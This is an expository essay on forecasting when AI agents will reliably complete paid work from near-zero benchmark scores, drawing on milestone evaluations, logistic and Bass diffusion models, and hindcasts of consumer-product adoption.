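In their example, an agent works on a 100-step task and may try each step up to 12 times. A check rejects half of all attempts, and 2 in 10,000 accepted results are wrong. The task then succeeds more than 95% of the time, with fewer than 200 attempts on average. Extra retries don't reduce α, the share of accepted results that are wrong. If α were 1%, the guaranteed success rate over 100 steps would fall to about 36%.

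### Measuring below the floor

Researchers have tried several ways to get information from agents that almost always fail. The simplest is partial credit. For *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Upwork had expert freelancers break each of 322 real jobs into 5 to 20 criteria, label each one as critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and grade it as pass or fail. Partial credit shows improvement long before an agent finishes any job, but it can overstate how often the agent will finish one. In the 35-step model, an agent that gets 90% of the steps right finishes 2.5% of its projects. Mazeika and colleagues also tried detailed checklists but gave them up, because a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

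Graders judged each piece of work as a whole to produce the automation rate. The Elo ratings, which come from comparing pairs of agents, were meant to register progress by agents that still fail. They ran from 411 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 509 for Manus, against 1,000 for the professionals, and newer models generally ranked higher. The ratings can also help identify noise in the automation rate. GPT-5 scored 0.8% with one software setup and 1.7% with another, but the setups' Elo ratings were 431 and 436, which imply nearly even odds between them, so the apparent doubling was probably luck.

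The ratings are much less useful for estimating how far agents are from success. A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, so Manus's rating implies that it should match a professional about 5.6% of the time, but it did so 2.5% of the time. Gemini's rating implies 3.3%, but its actual rate was 0.8%. Graders also agreed only 57% of the time on these comparisons, against 94% on outright success, although they rarely picked opposite winners.

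Another approach is to divide a task into ordered milestones, which Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024 to estimate how close models were to completing dangerous tasks. The evaluator starts the agent at each milestone as if it had completed everything before, measures how often it reaches the next one, and multiplies the rates. If there are four milestones and the agent passes each 30% of the time, its overall success rate is 0.8%, so 400 complete attempts would produce about three successes. A hundred attempts from each milestone would produce about 30 successes at every stage, which gives a much steadier estimate.

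Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested this method on ten tasks that were easy enough to measure directly. They ran 100 complete attempts per task and 100 per milestone, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. When they counted an attempt as successful only if it passed every milestone in order, the true rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on only one of the ten tasks. When they counted any attempt with the right final answer, as a client would, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven. The method's estimates were too low because agents sometimes reached the right answer after skipping a milestone or getting it wrong. The tasks were deliberately sequential, so the bias would probably be larger in work such as debugging, which people can do in many orders.

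Højmark and colleagues' test could not catch a possible bias in the other direction, because it started agents from their own successful attempts. Phuong's team had started them from a clean solution written by a person. A real agent reaches the fourth milestone with clutter left over from its earlier work, and if Zhao's result carries over, that clutter makes the next step harder.

Phuong and colleagues used a fallback method for tasks where the agent could not get past a milestone. For each step, an expert looks at several of the model's suggestions, ranked by how likely the model was to produce them, and picks the first one that makes progress. Picking the suggestion in place i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even picking the top suggestion halves the estimate, so a ten-step task gets an estimate of 1 in 1,024 when the model's top suggestion works at every step.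 Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the true rates.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. It calculates how many further attempts one could allow the agent while staying 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. Counting each try at a milestone as one attempt, the answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed. The calculation assumes that the agent does no better in real use than in the test. The paper is about dangerous tasks, but the lower figure also applies to a client whose agent saves its progress, so a record of only failures should reassure that client's freelancers much less than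 it seems to.

With enough computing power, researchers can also measure very low success rates by running more attempts. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had models answer the same question up to 100,000 times, stopping after one or two correct answers, and divided the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. They found steady improvement in small models at success rates near 1 in 100,000, where an ordinary test would show only zeros. They then trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and used them to predict the success rates of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. They predicted 5.99% and measured 5.99% on a set of programming problems, and predicted 0.31% and measured 0.26% on a puzzle about guessing films from emojis.

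The exact match is impressive, but the step from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters is short, and the worst prediction was about a fifth too high. Stopping at the first success also inflates the estimate, because a lucky early answer counts for so much. For a question with a true success rate of 1%, the average estimate is 4.7%, and waiting for two successes lowers it to 1.9%. The larger obstacle for paid work is that someone has to judge every attempt. A program can check code instantly, but graders of the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes per evaluation on average, so grading 100,000 attempts at one project would take one person about 19,000 hours.

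Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, reduce the testing needed by extrapolating. They wanted to predict whether any of tens of thousands of requests would get a model to give out dangerous information, after testing 100 to 1,000 requests. For each tested request, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer, often directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words. They then fitted a straight line to a transformed version of the ten highest estimates and extended it to larger numbers of requests. Their forecast of the worst case was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off.

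Applied to agents, this method would estimate the success rate on the easiest project in a much larger pool, which could help someone looking for the first jobs worth automating. It would not predict the average success rate. It also would not predict how quickly models will improve, because it extrapolates across requests to one fixed model.

### Whether sudden jumps are an artifact of the scoring

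An older argument about whether abilities really appear suddenly bears on all these methods. In 2022 *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and noted that extrapolating from small models would not have predicted it. The paper was about model size, but the same worry applies to extrapolating over time.

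Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument, measures such as accuracy or exact match jump, while the probability a model assigns to each correct word improves smoothly. In the table of 35 steps, for example, reliability per step rises evenly, but the success rate stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

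Hu and colleagues agree that finer measurement reveals gradual progress, but they object that a smooth substitute measure does not explain the sudden rise in the one people care about. They also dispute that a chain of steps explains their own most sudden cases. If each step improves in the usual way as models grow, the easy steps improve first and the hardest one then limits the whole task, so progress should slow down. On five of eight unusual tasks, progress sped up, and their method could fit those curves afterwards but not predict them. They suggest that a model may contain several ways of solving a problem, with a better one taking over at some size, but they call their test of this superficial.

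Later work has not settled on either side. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Du and colleagues' finding that some abilities appear once a model's error on its training task falls below a certain level, even with continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

A simpler reply to the mirage argument, for paid work, is that buyers also score all-or-nothing. A client who commissioned an eight-minute video and received eight seconds, one of the failures Mazeika and colleagues describe, will not pay one-sixtieth of the price. Even if the jump in success rate comes from the scoring, the same jump would appear in the work buyers accept, which is what the forecast is about. This reply is weaker where someone can cheaply finish what the agent started, because a nearly acceptable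 draft then has value.

Even so, Schaeffer and his coauthors may be right that a smoother quantity underlies the success rate, which would help a forecaster. In the chain model without recovery, cutting the error rate per step to a quarter of its value raises a 2.5% success rate to about 40%, however many steps there are. Starting from either end of the interval around Manus's score, 1.2% or 5.3%, gives about 33% or 48%, so uncertainty in the starting score has a limited effect on the result. The forecaster needs to know how fast errors are falling, and a single score near zero contains no information about that.

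## Why the start of an S-curve does not reveal the rest

Estimating how fast agents are improving takes a series of scores, not a single score near zero. If the improvement follows an S-curve, even a long series usually isn't enough to estimate where it will stop until the curve has passed its midpoint, for reasons that follow from the logistic formula.

### How the ceiling drops out of the formula

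The logistic formula, with its ceiling L, growth rate k and midpoint t₀, is

p(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Long before the midpoint, the term e^(−k(t − t₀)) is a large number. When the score is a hundredth of the ceiling, the term equals 99, and dropping the 1 next to it changes the result by about 1%. What remains is

p(t) ≈ L e^(k(t − t₀)) = (L e^(−kt₀)) e^(kt)

This is an exponential. The growth rate k appears alone in the last exponent, so a forecaster can estimate it from how quickly the scores multiply. The ceiling and the midpoint appear only inside the brackets, whose value is the height of the curve at time zero. Any ceiling and midpoint that give the same height produce the same early curve. With a growth rate of 0.25 a month, for example, doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint 2.8 months later leaves the early scores almost unchanged.

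The same thing shows up in the formula for the curve's speed:

dp/dt = k p (1 − p/L)

The last factor is the slowing term, which starts near 1 and falls to 0 as the score reaches the ceiling. At a score of 1%, it is 0.99 if the ceiling is 100% and 0.95 if the ceiling is 20%. Telling these ceilings apart at that point requires detecting a 4% difference in growth without already knowing the underlying growth rate.

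Early data can still rule out low ceilings. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* simulates 22 early size measurements of a growing clump of cells and fits a logistic curve to them. The fit shows that the final size must be larger than the sizes already observed, but sets no upper limit.

### Two curves with the same beginning

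Suppose two benchmarks of 240 projects each start with a success rate of 1%, and on both the success rate grows at 0.25 a month. One has a ceiling of 100% and the other a ceiling of 20%. To compare them, it helps to write the logistic curve in terms of its starting value p₀:

p(t) = p₀L / (p₀ + (L − p₀)e^(−kt))

| Month | Score with a 100% ceiling | Score with a 20% ceiling | Expected successes out of 240 |
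|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2 and 2 |
| 3 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 5 and 5 |
| 6 | 4.3% | 3.8% | 10 and 9 |
| 12 | 16.9% | 10.3% | 40 and 25 |
| 18 | 47.6% | 16.5% | 114 and 40 |
| 24 | 80.3% | 19.1% | 193 and 46 |

After six months the curves differ by about one successful project, while chance alone typically moves a score of ten successes by about three. A benchmark would need roughly 6,000 projects for the gap at month six to reach two standard errors, even if the forecaster knew the starting value and growth rate exactly. Yet trying an agent first on a $600 project breaks even at a 13% success rate, which the first curve reaches in month 11 and the second in month 14. If each attempt costs $150, the break-even rate is 30%, which the first curve reaches in month 15 and the second never reaches.

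By month 12 the gap is large enough to see, but only if the forecaster knows the growth rate. Otherwise, a curve with a 100% ceiling and a growth rate of 0.20 a month fits too. It starts at 1% and reaches 10.3% at month 12, as does the curve with the 20% ceiling. The two again differ by about one project at month six, but by month 24 the curve with the 100% ceiling is at 57% and the other is at 19%. The two match at month 12 even though the curve with the 20% ceiling passed its midpoint just before then.

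### The same problem in the Bass model

Forecasters of product sales face a similar difficulty. Frank Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, proposed that the timing of someone's first purchase depends on how many people have already bought. In his model, a person who has not yet adopted the product has a chance of adopting it now equal to

p + qF

where F is the share of eventual adopters who have already done so. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the tendency to adopt regardless of what others do. (It has nothing to do with the success rate, which uses the same letter.) The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly existing users draw in new ones.

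To get from this chance to sales, let m be the number of people who will ever adopt and N the number who already have. Multiplying the chance of adopting by the m − N people still left, and putting N/m for F, gives the sales in each period:

sales = pm + (q − p)N − qN²/m

The last term slows growth, but it is tiny early on because N is small compared with m. Without that term, m appears only in the product pm, so a large market with few innovators and a small market with many have about the same early sales.

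*The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, uses the example of a room temperature control unit with p = 0.1, q = 0.41 and a market of 16 million. A hypothetical second market of 32 million, with p = 0.05 and q = 0.36, has the same first-year sales of 1.6 million. Second-year sales are 2.03 million in the first market and 2.07 million in the second. Sales don't begin to separate clearly until the third year, when they are 2.39 and 2.59 million, even though the second market is twice the size of the first.

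*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proves that when adoption spreads mostly by imitation, an unbiased estimate of the market size m is unreliable until roughly m^(2/3) people have adopted. For a market of a million people, that is about 10,000 adopters, or 1% of the market. But growth by imitation is exponential, so reaching 10,000 adopters takes two-thirds as long as reaching a million, because the logarithm of 10,000 is two-thirds of the logarithm of a million. The forecaster therefore has to wait until about two-thirds of the time to peak sales has passed. The wait is shorter for products that many people buy without seeing others use them.

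The proof gives a best case because it assumes that the forecaster already knows the other parameters. It also depends on counting adopters. At 1% adoption, a firm in that market would have 10,000 sales to analyze, whereas 1% of the Remote Labor Index is two or three projects.

Baek and colleagues then tested which unknown parameter makes the forecasts inaccurate, using a closely related model of epidemics and US records of flu-like illness. Two-thirds of the way to a season's peak, about half of the forecasts of the peak's height were wrong by more than 50%. When they gave the model the true size of the affected population, which sets the curve's ceiling, almost 90% of the forecasts came within 50%. Once the ceiling was known, the other parameters were easy to estimate.

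### Fitting curves to simulated data

An S-curve fitted to early data can be badly wrong even when the data really do come from an S-curve. Constance Crozier showed this with a simulation in April 2020, when many people were fitting such curves to COVID-19 deaths. She picked an S-curve at random, added random errors to points along it, and refitted the curve by least squares as each new point came in. The fitted curve was far off during the exponential phase and still wrong after more than 40 points, well into the steep middle. It matched the original curve only when the data began to level off.

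John D. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, ran a similar exercise with a curve that has a ceiling of 1 and a midpoint at time 0. He sampled the curve at 16 random times, added errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and tried to recover the ceiling, planning to repeat this 1,000 times. With data from time −5 to −2, where the curve is below 12% of its ceiling, the software failed to find an answer. It also failed with data up to the midpoint. With data up to time 2, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and with data up to time 3, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

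Cook's exercise exaggerates the noise. His errors are large for the early part of the curve, where most of the true values are below 0.05, whereas a benchmark of 240 projects has a sampling error of about one percentage point at a score of 2.5%. But more data would not have made the early fits reliable. A reader who repeated the exercise with 10,000 points from the left tail reported that the growth rate came out close to its true value, with a 90% interval of 0.91 to 1.01. The ceiling and midpoint remained poorly determined, because a higher ceiling could always make up for a later midpoint.

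*Sigmoids Behaving Badly* (2021), by Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, examines forecasting with S-curves, or sigmoids, in general. S-curves often fit past data well, but the paper shows that they tend to fit later data poorly unless the fitted data span the curve's midpoint. Its explanation is that data from the growth phase contain little information about the slowing term, and data from the slowing phase contain little about growth.

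Armstrong has also argued that guessing the form of the slowing term is harder than fitting the logistic's parameters. He drew several curves that start with the same value and slope but follow different rules for slowing. One is an ordinary logistic, another never slows, and a third grows exponentially until it reaches one-third, then slows abruptly and stops at two-thirds. Even perfect measurements of the third curve below one-third would contain no trace of the slowing. Something like this could easily happen with a new product if the early buyers are different kinds of people from the later ones.

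Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 curves to simulated data to find out how much of an S-curve is enough to estimate its ceiling. Their rule of thumb is that a forecaster who has at least half of the curve, with each point accurate to better than 10%, will estimate the ceiling to within 20% at a confidence level of 90%. Manus's six successes have a relative error of about 40%, so they don't meet the accuracy condition, and reaching 10% at that success rate would take about 3,900 projects. Fable 5.2's 99 successes are accurate to about 8%, but whether they cover half of the curve depends on the ceiling, which is what the forecaster is trying to estimate.

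### Fitted ceilings tend to be too low

Early data are compatible with almost any ceiling above the highest score so far, but fitting software still returns a single estimate, which tends to be low. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis, who estimated he had made 15,000 to 20,000 fits to historical data, warned that a fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows. Noise in the data makes this worse. His workaround is to fit the curve several times with different weights on the points and keep the highest reasonable ceiling.

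Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, found the same tendency in the Bass model. The estimated market size is often close to the number of people who have already adopted, which implies that adoption is nearly over. In their simulations this happened even when the data came from a true Bass curve. Under realistic conditions the fit could put the market size 20% too low and the imitation coefficient 30% too high. Adding later observations raised the estimated market size by about as much as it did for twelve real innovations. In an analysis of six innovations, making the model more flexible with extra parameters caused the estimates to drift more as observations were added.

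The direction of the drift also varies. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found opposite patterns depending on whether the true curve leans left or right.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fits S-curves to METR's time horizons. It places one midpoint just after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and another in the near future, and predicts a plateau soon afterward. The S-curve had a lower error on past data than an exponential, but it also had more parameters, and Sandberg and Armstrong's group warned against trusting a good fit to the past. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reproduces METR's plot up to its last update in May 2026, and the rise was still exponential, with no sign of the plateau. Three months is a short test,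 though, and the paper also raises doubts about what time horizons measure.

### Getting the ceiling from somewhere else

If early data cannot determine the ceiling, forecasters have to estimate it from other information. Lilien and colleagues advise firms to estimate the market size separately, for instance by asking people whether they intend to buy, and to use sales data only for the other two parameters. Similarly, Baek and colleagues estimated the size of COVID-19 outbreaks in regions that had passed their peak, then used those estimates for similar regions where infections were still rising. For forecasts made long before the target date, this was much more accurate than fitting each region separately.

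Armstrong suggests first identifying what would force growth to stop, such as the size of the population a disease can infect. He would then draw a pure exponential and judge how far the real curve will lag behind it.

Benchmarks look easier to forecast because nobody can complete more than 100% of the tasks. Setting the ceiling L to 100% leaves two unknowns, the growth rate and the midpoint. On the log-odds scale the curve is a straight line, with its slope set by the growth rate and its position by the midpoint. Two accurate scores determine the line and a third can test it. The start of the curve is still nearly exponential, but a forecaster who knows the starting height, the growth rate and the ceiling can calculate the midpoint.

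The Remote Labor Index in July 2026 is the clearest example of what this depends on. The table uses only two scores, 2.5% from October 2025 and 15.8% from July 2026, and every curve in it passes exactly through both. The last row uses a Gompertz curve, an S-curve that rises relatively quickly at first and approaches its ceiling more slowly than a logistic.

| Curve | Ceiling | Months from July 2026 to 30% | To 50% | To 85% |
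|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 100% | 3.7 | 7.5 | 15.4 |
| Logistic | 90% | 3.8 | 7.9 | 19.6 |
| Logistic | 60% | 4.4 | 11.2 | never |
| Logistic | 40% | 6.0 | never | never |
| Gompertz | 100% | 5.5 | 12.7 | 31.5 |

In July a forecaster had no statistical reason to prefer any row. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, which ruled out the 40% ceiling but none of the others, although they had all predicted a lower score for that month.

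### What a 100% ceiling leaves open

The true ceiling may be below 100% because some tasks are faulty, or because graders would reject some of the work however good it was. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits growth curves to the best scores on several older benchmarks. The fitted ceiling is 94% for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, a Gompertz curve fits best but has an impossible ceiling of 104%. Fitted ceilings can therefore be too high or too low, and a forecaster would do better to look for faulty tasks directly.

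A few faulty tasks delay high thresholds much more than low ones. In the table, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 90% delays the 50% crossing by less than two weeks but the 85% crossing by four months. Most of the break-even points for a $600 project are low enough that a forecaster can ignore a small error in the ceiling. But a $200 project with $150 attempts needs a 90% success rate to break even, which agents never quite reach if the ceiling is 90%.

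The growth rate can also change, as it has on the index. On the log-odds scale, the best score rose by 0.22 units a month between October 2025 and July 2026. It then rose by 0.36 units up to Opus 5.5 in October, about half the earlier pace, before Fable 5.2 added 0.96 units in a single release. A straight line through these points averages over a few large jumps, and a line refitted in late October would have predicted a later crossing than one fitted in July. Some of the earlier rise also came from the better software and larger budgets that the organizers gave the agents, and there is no reason for those to keep improving at the same rate.

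Finally, the curve may not be logistic. The Gompertz curve in the table has the same 100% ceiling as the first logistic and fits the same two scores, but it reaches 50% five months later. *EdgeBench* (2026) gives a reason to expect such departures. It studies how an agent's score rises with working time rather than calendar date, but its argument applies to any average over many tasks. If some tasks progress quickly and others slowly, the fast ones may dominate early progress and the slow ones later progress, so the average can be smooth and S-shaped without following the logistic equation. *EdgeBench* also cautions against treating a ceiling fitted over a short period as a lasting upper bound.

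The Remote Labor Index seems likely to behave this way, because the first successes were concentrated in a few kinds of work, such as audio editing and report writing. Suppose a fifth of the projects were of those kinds and agents mastered them first. The score would climb toward 20% and flatten, like the lower curve in the two-ceiling example, then rise again once agents learned to do the rest. Someone fitting a curve during the flat stretch would have data from before and after a midpoint, as Sandberg and Armstrong's group recommend, but would still underestimate the ceiling.

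## How early forecasts of new consumer products turned out

Marketing researchers have tried to forecast whole S-curves from their early part since the 1960s. A company that launches a new appliance wants to know how many it will eventually sell and when sales will peak. Sales of many of the products they studied peaked long ago, so researchers can run hindcasts, in which they fit a model only to the data available at some past date and compare its forecast with what happened next.

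The best-known success is also one of the oldest. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, Bass tested his model on eleven durables (long-lasting products such as household appliances) and reported that it predicted the size and date of the sales peak well. He also made a long-range forecast of color television sales, which is the model's best-known forecast.

Bass's results are weaker evidence than they seem. The eleven peaks had already happened when he fitted his curves, and a curve fitted to the years around a peak will usually put the peak in the right place. The color television forecast was about the future, but it covered only one product, and one success is little evidence of how often such forecasts fail.

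### Forecasts made before the peak

Heeler and Hustad (1980), in *Problems in Predicting New Product Growth for Consumer Durables*, applied the model internationally and found that its estimates were unstable when data were limited. They also found that differences between countries limited its use, and that it consistently predicted that first purchases would peak earlier than they did.

The errors in the fitted parameters help explain the early peaks. Van den Bulte and Lilien tracked the estimates for twelve innovations as they added later years of data. On average, when the number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated market size m rose by about 5%, the imitation coefficient q fell by about 10%, and the innovation coefficient p rose by about 15%. At those rates, a firm that estimated a market of 150,000 buyers when it had 100,000 customers would estimate about 214,000 by the time it had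 200,000, so its estimate would keep rising and stay just above its number of customers.

The table shows how biases of the size found in simulations (m and p 20% too low, q 30% too high) would affect a crossing date. The true curve has p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, which are ordinary values for consumer products, and the fitted curve has all three errors.

| Share of the true market that has adopted | Year on the true curve | Year on the fitted curve |
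|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| 75% | 11.8 | 13.1 |
| 90% | 14.4 | never |

Annual sales peak in year 7.9 on the fitted curve, earlier than the true peak in year 9.0. Heeler and Hustad found an error in the same direction. The fitted dates for 25% and 50% are nearly right because the high q makes up for the low ceiling. The date for 75% is more than a year late, and the fitted curve never reaches 90%, which is above its ceiling. A forecast can therefore date a low threshold well even if its ceiling is badly wrong, so getting an early threshold right is only weak evidence that the later dates are right.

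In a hindcast, *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fits a Bass curve to 33 quarters of data on households installing solar panels and forecasts the next five. The forecasts were off by 47% on average. The paper attributes the errors to adoption being at an early stage, before the data had taken on the S-shape that the model fits.

The fitted parameters put the peak in about quarter 97, so the 33 quarters of data, more than eight years, covered only a third of the time to the peak. Baek and colleagues found that a reliable estimate of the market size takes about two-thirds. How far the product has moved along its curve matters more than the number of years of data.

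That can mean a long wait. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of lecture notes on marketing research, gives an average time to peak sales of 16 years in developed countries and 19 in developing ones. Two-thirds of 16 years is almost 11 years, and by then a manufacturer has made most of the factory and pricing decisions it wanted the forecast for.

### How little happens before take-off

Most of these studies leave out the very beginning of the curve. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014) report in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* that Bass suggested applying his model only once adoptions reach 1 to 3% of their peak level. Golder and Tellis (1997) observed in *Will It Ever Fly?* that diffusion researchers often use sales data only from takeoff onward.

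Golder and Tellis studied the take-off in sales of new kinds of household durables. Sales stayed low for years and then jumped by more than 400% on average. To date the take-off, Golder and Tellis set a threshold for yearly sales growth that is lower for products that already sell more. Growth from 1,000 units to 3,000 might not count as a take-off, while a much smaller percentage increase could count for a product that sells a million. This rule identified the take-off correctly in more than 90% of their product categories.

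In the 16 categories launched after the Second World War, take-off came six years after launch on average. By then the price had fallen to 63% of the introductory price, but only 1.7% of potential buyers had bought the product. This low market penetration is the closest parallel in the marketing literature to a benchmark score near the floor. In the fifth year, sales of one of these products would have looked much like sales of a product that never took off.

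The managers they talked to had little idea that a take-off was coming. Many did not know that most successful new durables have one, and their sales forecasts tended to be straight lines. Earlier psychological experiments give a reason to expect this. A 2014 review by Goodwin and colleagues cites some in which people could not accurately forecast exponential growth, and others in which they had trouble extending even simple linear trends.

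Golder and Tellis then used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet, to predict the year of take-off. Its main inputs were price, year of introduction and market penetration. The expected average error was 1.9 years for predictions made at launch and 1.2 years for predictions made one year ahead. Golder and Tellis consider this a tremendous improvement on assuming that every product takes off after six years. The model would help a company decide whether to keep supporting a product that sells poorly, but an error of 1.2 years on a one-year forecast is too large for anyone who needs to know the year.

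The price and penetration figures need careful interpretation because lower prices bring in buyers, but growing sales also let manufacturers cut prices. Golder and Tellis list this two-way effect among the limitations of their study. Many of the products took off near a price of $1,000, $500 or $100, so psychological price points may have mattered as well as the size of the discount.

The average time to take-off also depends on when and where a product goes on sale, so a forecaster needs to know about the buyers as well as the product. Categories launched before the Second World War took 18 years on average, three times as long as those launched later. *Global Takeoff of New Products* covers 16 products in 31 countries and finds that the time to take-off varies substantially between developed and developing countries and between products for work and products for fun. Products took off fastest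 in Japan and Norway.

Sales can also fall after a product takes off. Goodwin and colleagues describe two studies, from 2002 and 2011, in which sales of many products grew rapidly, dropped significantly and later recovered to their earlier peak. These dips, known as saddles, tend to last several years. Possible causes include economic slumps, differences between early and later buyers, and customers waiting for a better version. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve during a saddle would probably mistake the first peak for the market's limit.

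### Borrowing the curve from older products

When a new product has no sales history, a company can estimate the shape of its sales curve from similar older products, a method called forecasting by analogy. The company fits the Bass model to the older products, uses their values of p and q for the new one, and estimates the market size separately, for example from a survey.

The method requires past estimates. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) compiled 213 applications from 15 articles and related the models' parameters to the type of innovation, country and estimation method. The applications cover fewer than 213 products because researchers sometimes used the same data.

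For a long time, hardly anyone tested whether forecasting a new product's sales from those of an older one works. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*, describe an early attempt by Bass and colleagues to forecast satellite television subscriptions from 1994 to 1999. Managers judged that subscriptions would grow more like cable television subscriptions in the 1980s than color television sales in the 1960s. The results were promising, but there were only five observations to check them against. Another study had two observations, and a third had none.

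In a much larger test, Goodwin and colleagues started with US sales figures for 97 electronic goods launched between 1946 and 2007. They took p and q from 23 products launched before 1995, such as videocassette recorders, fax machines and cordless telephones, and used them to forecast the annual sales of 21 later products, including digital cameras, smartphones and DVD players. They checked the forecasts against 210 yearly sales figures.

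The error is the average yearly miss divided by the product's average annual sales. An ordinary percentage error would exaggerate misses in the first years, when sales are tiny. A forecast of zero sales in every year has an error of exactly 100% on this measure, which is a useful baseline.

| Source of p and q | Average error | Average error without personal video recorders |
|---|---|---|
| The product's own sales, fitted afterward | 13.7% | 14.0% |
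| The best single past product, chosen with hindsight | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Average of all 23 past products | 53.3% | 50.5% |
| Average of the five most similar | 53.4% | 46.8% |
| Regression on product characteristics | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| Weighted average of the three most similar | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| The single most similar | 64.9% | 60.5% |
| One past product picked at random | 69.3% | 66.1% |
| Published averages for 13 electronics products | 103.1% | 89.7% |

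The methods in the first two rows use information that no forecaster would have had. The best of the other methods have errors of around 50%, about half the error of forecasting zero sales. The published averages did slightly worse than forecasting zero. Goodwin and colleagues compared their errors with those in two earlier studies of company forecasts, which found errors of 49% for new consumer products and roughly 60% for products new to the world. So forecasting by analogy did about as well as companies' own methods.

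Choosing a past product carefully did not help much. Goodwin and colleagues rated how similar products were on 13 characteristics, such as whether a product was portable, whether a small business would find it useful, and how many days an average earner would have to work to buy it. The single most similar product did not give significantly better forecasts than one picked at random. Averaging over several products helped more, and most of the gain came from the first five or six.

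Smartphones show why this is difficult. A Bass curve fitted to smartphone sales afterward had an error of only 2.1%, but the average of all 23 past products gave an error of 59.5%, and even the best single product, chosen with hindsight, gave 45.1%. The curve had the right form, but none of the older products had the right parameters. Errors for personal video recorders were larger, between 115% and 269% for every method that drew on several of the study's own 23 past products.

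Part of the problem is that newer products spread faster. The regression method predicted values of q that were 0.26 too low on average. For a product with ten observations, the equation from Goodwin and colleagues gives an increase in q of about 0.28 between the two periods, from 0.36 to 0.65, which is close to that error. The increase of 0.485 that they report applies to a product with no observations. If p is 0.02, a q of 0.36 puts the sales peak in year 7.6 and a q of 0.65 puts it in year 5.2. Forecasts based on older products therefore tend to put the peak too late, whereas curves fitted to a product's own early sales tend to put it too early.

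Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the internet may have strengthened word of mouth, and cite another study that points to rapidly falling prices. No one in 1995 could have measured the change from the products then available.

Product type helped less than one might expect in choosing which past products to compare with a new one. Goodwin and colleagues also analyzed published parameters for 54 products in five groups, from agricultural equipment to consumer electronics. After allowing for launch date, market size and the length of the sales record, they found no significant difference in p or q between the groups, so a medical device may be as good a guide to a new television as another television.

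The errors in the table also come from forecasts made with a known market size. Goodwin and colleagues took it from a curve fitted to each new product's full sales record, so errors in real use would probably be larger. Companies usually estimate market size from surveys or managers' judgment. Managers who want resources for their product have a reason to overestimate its prospects, and customers may not know what they would do with a product they have never seen.

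Surveys can correct for some of this by weighting each answer by how many people who gave it bought similar products in the past. In one example in Goodwin and colleagues' 2014 review, the most confident answer counts as 0.96 of a purchase and the next as 0.36. The review also describes an experiment that asked students how likely they were to buy a phone with GPS by various future dates. Its forecasts were very accurate, but they covered one product, looked at most 24 months ahead, and were checked against only eight data points, which were not independent of one another.

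### Combining old products with new data

Once a product has a few years of sales, a forecaster can combine those figures with the record of older products. Sultan and colleagues proposed doing this with a Bayesian method, which starts from an estimate based on past products and revises it as new data arrive, giving more weight to more precise information.

Suppose past products have an average q of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the new product's early sales give an estimate of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.20. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives a combined estimate of 0.44, close to the average for past products. If further years of sales cut the standard error to 0.05 and the new product's own estimate is still 0.60, the combined estimate rises to 0.56. The past record keeps the forecast from following a few noisy early sales figures, and it has less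 influence as data on the new product accumulate.

This method is useful only if the new product resembles the old ones. If imitation has become much faster, as it seems to have in electronics, the method pulls the forecast toward an outdated value, most strongly when the forecaster has the least data.

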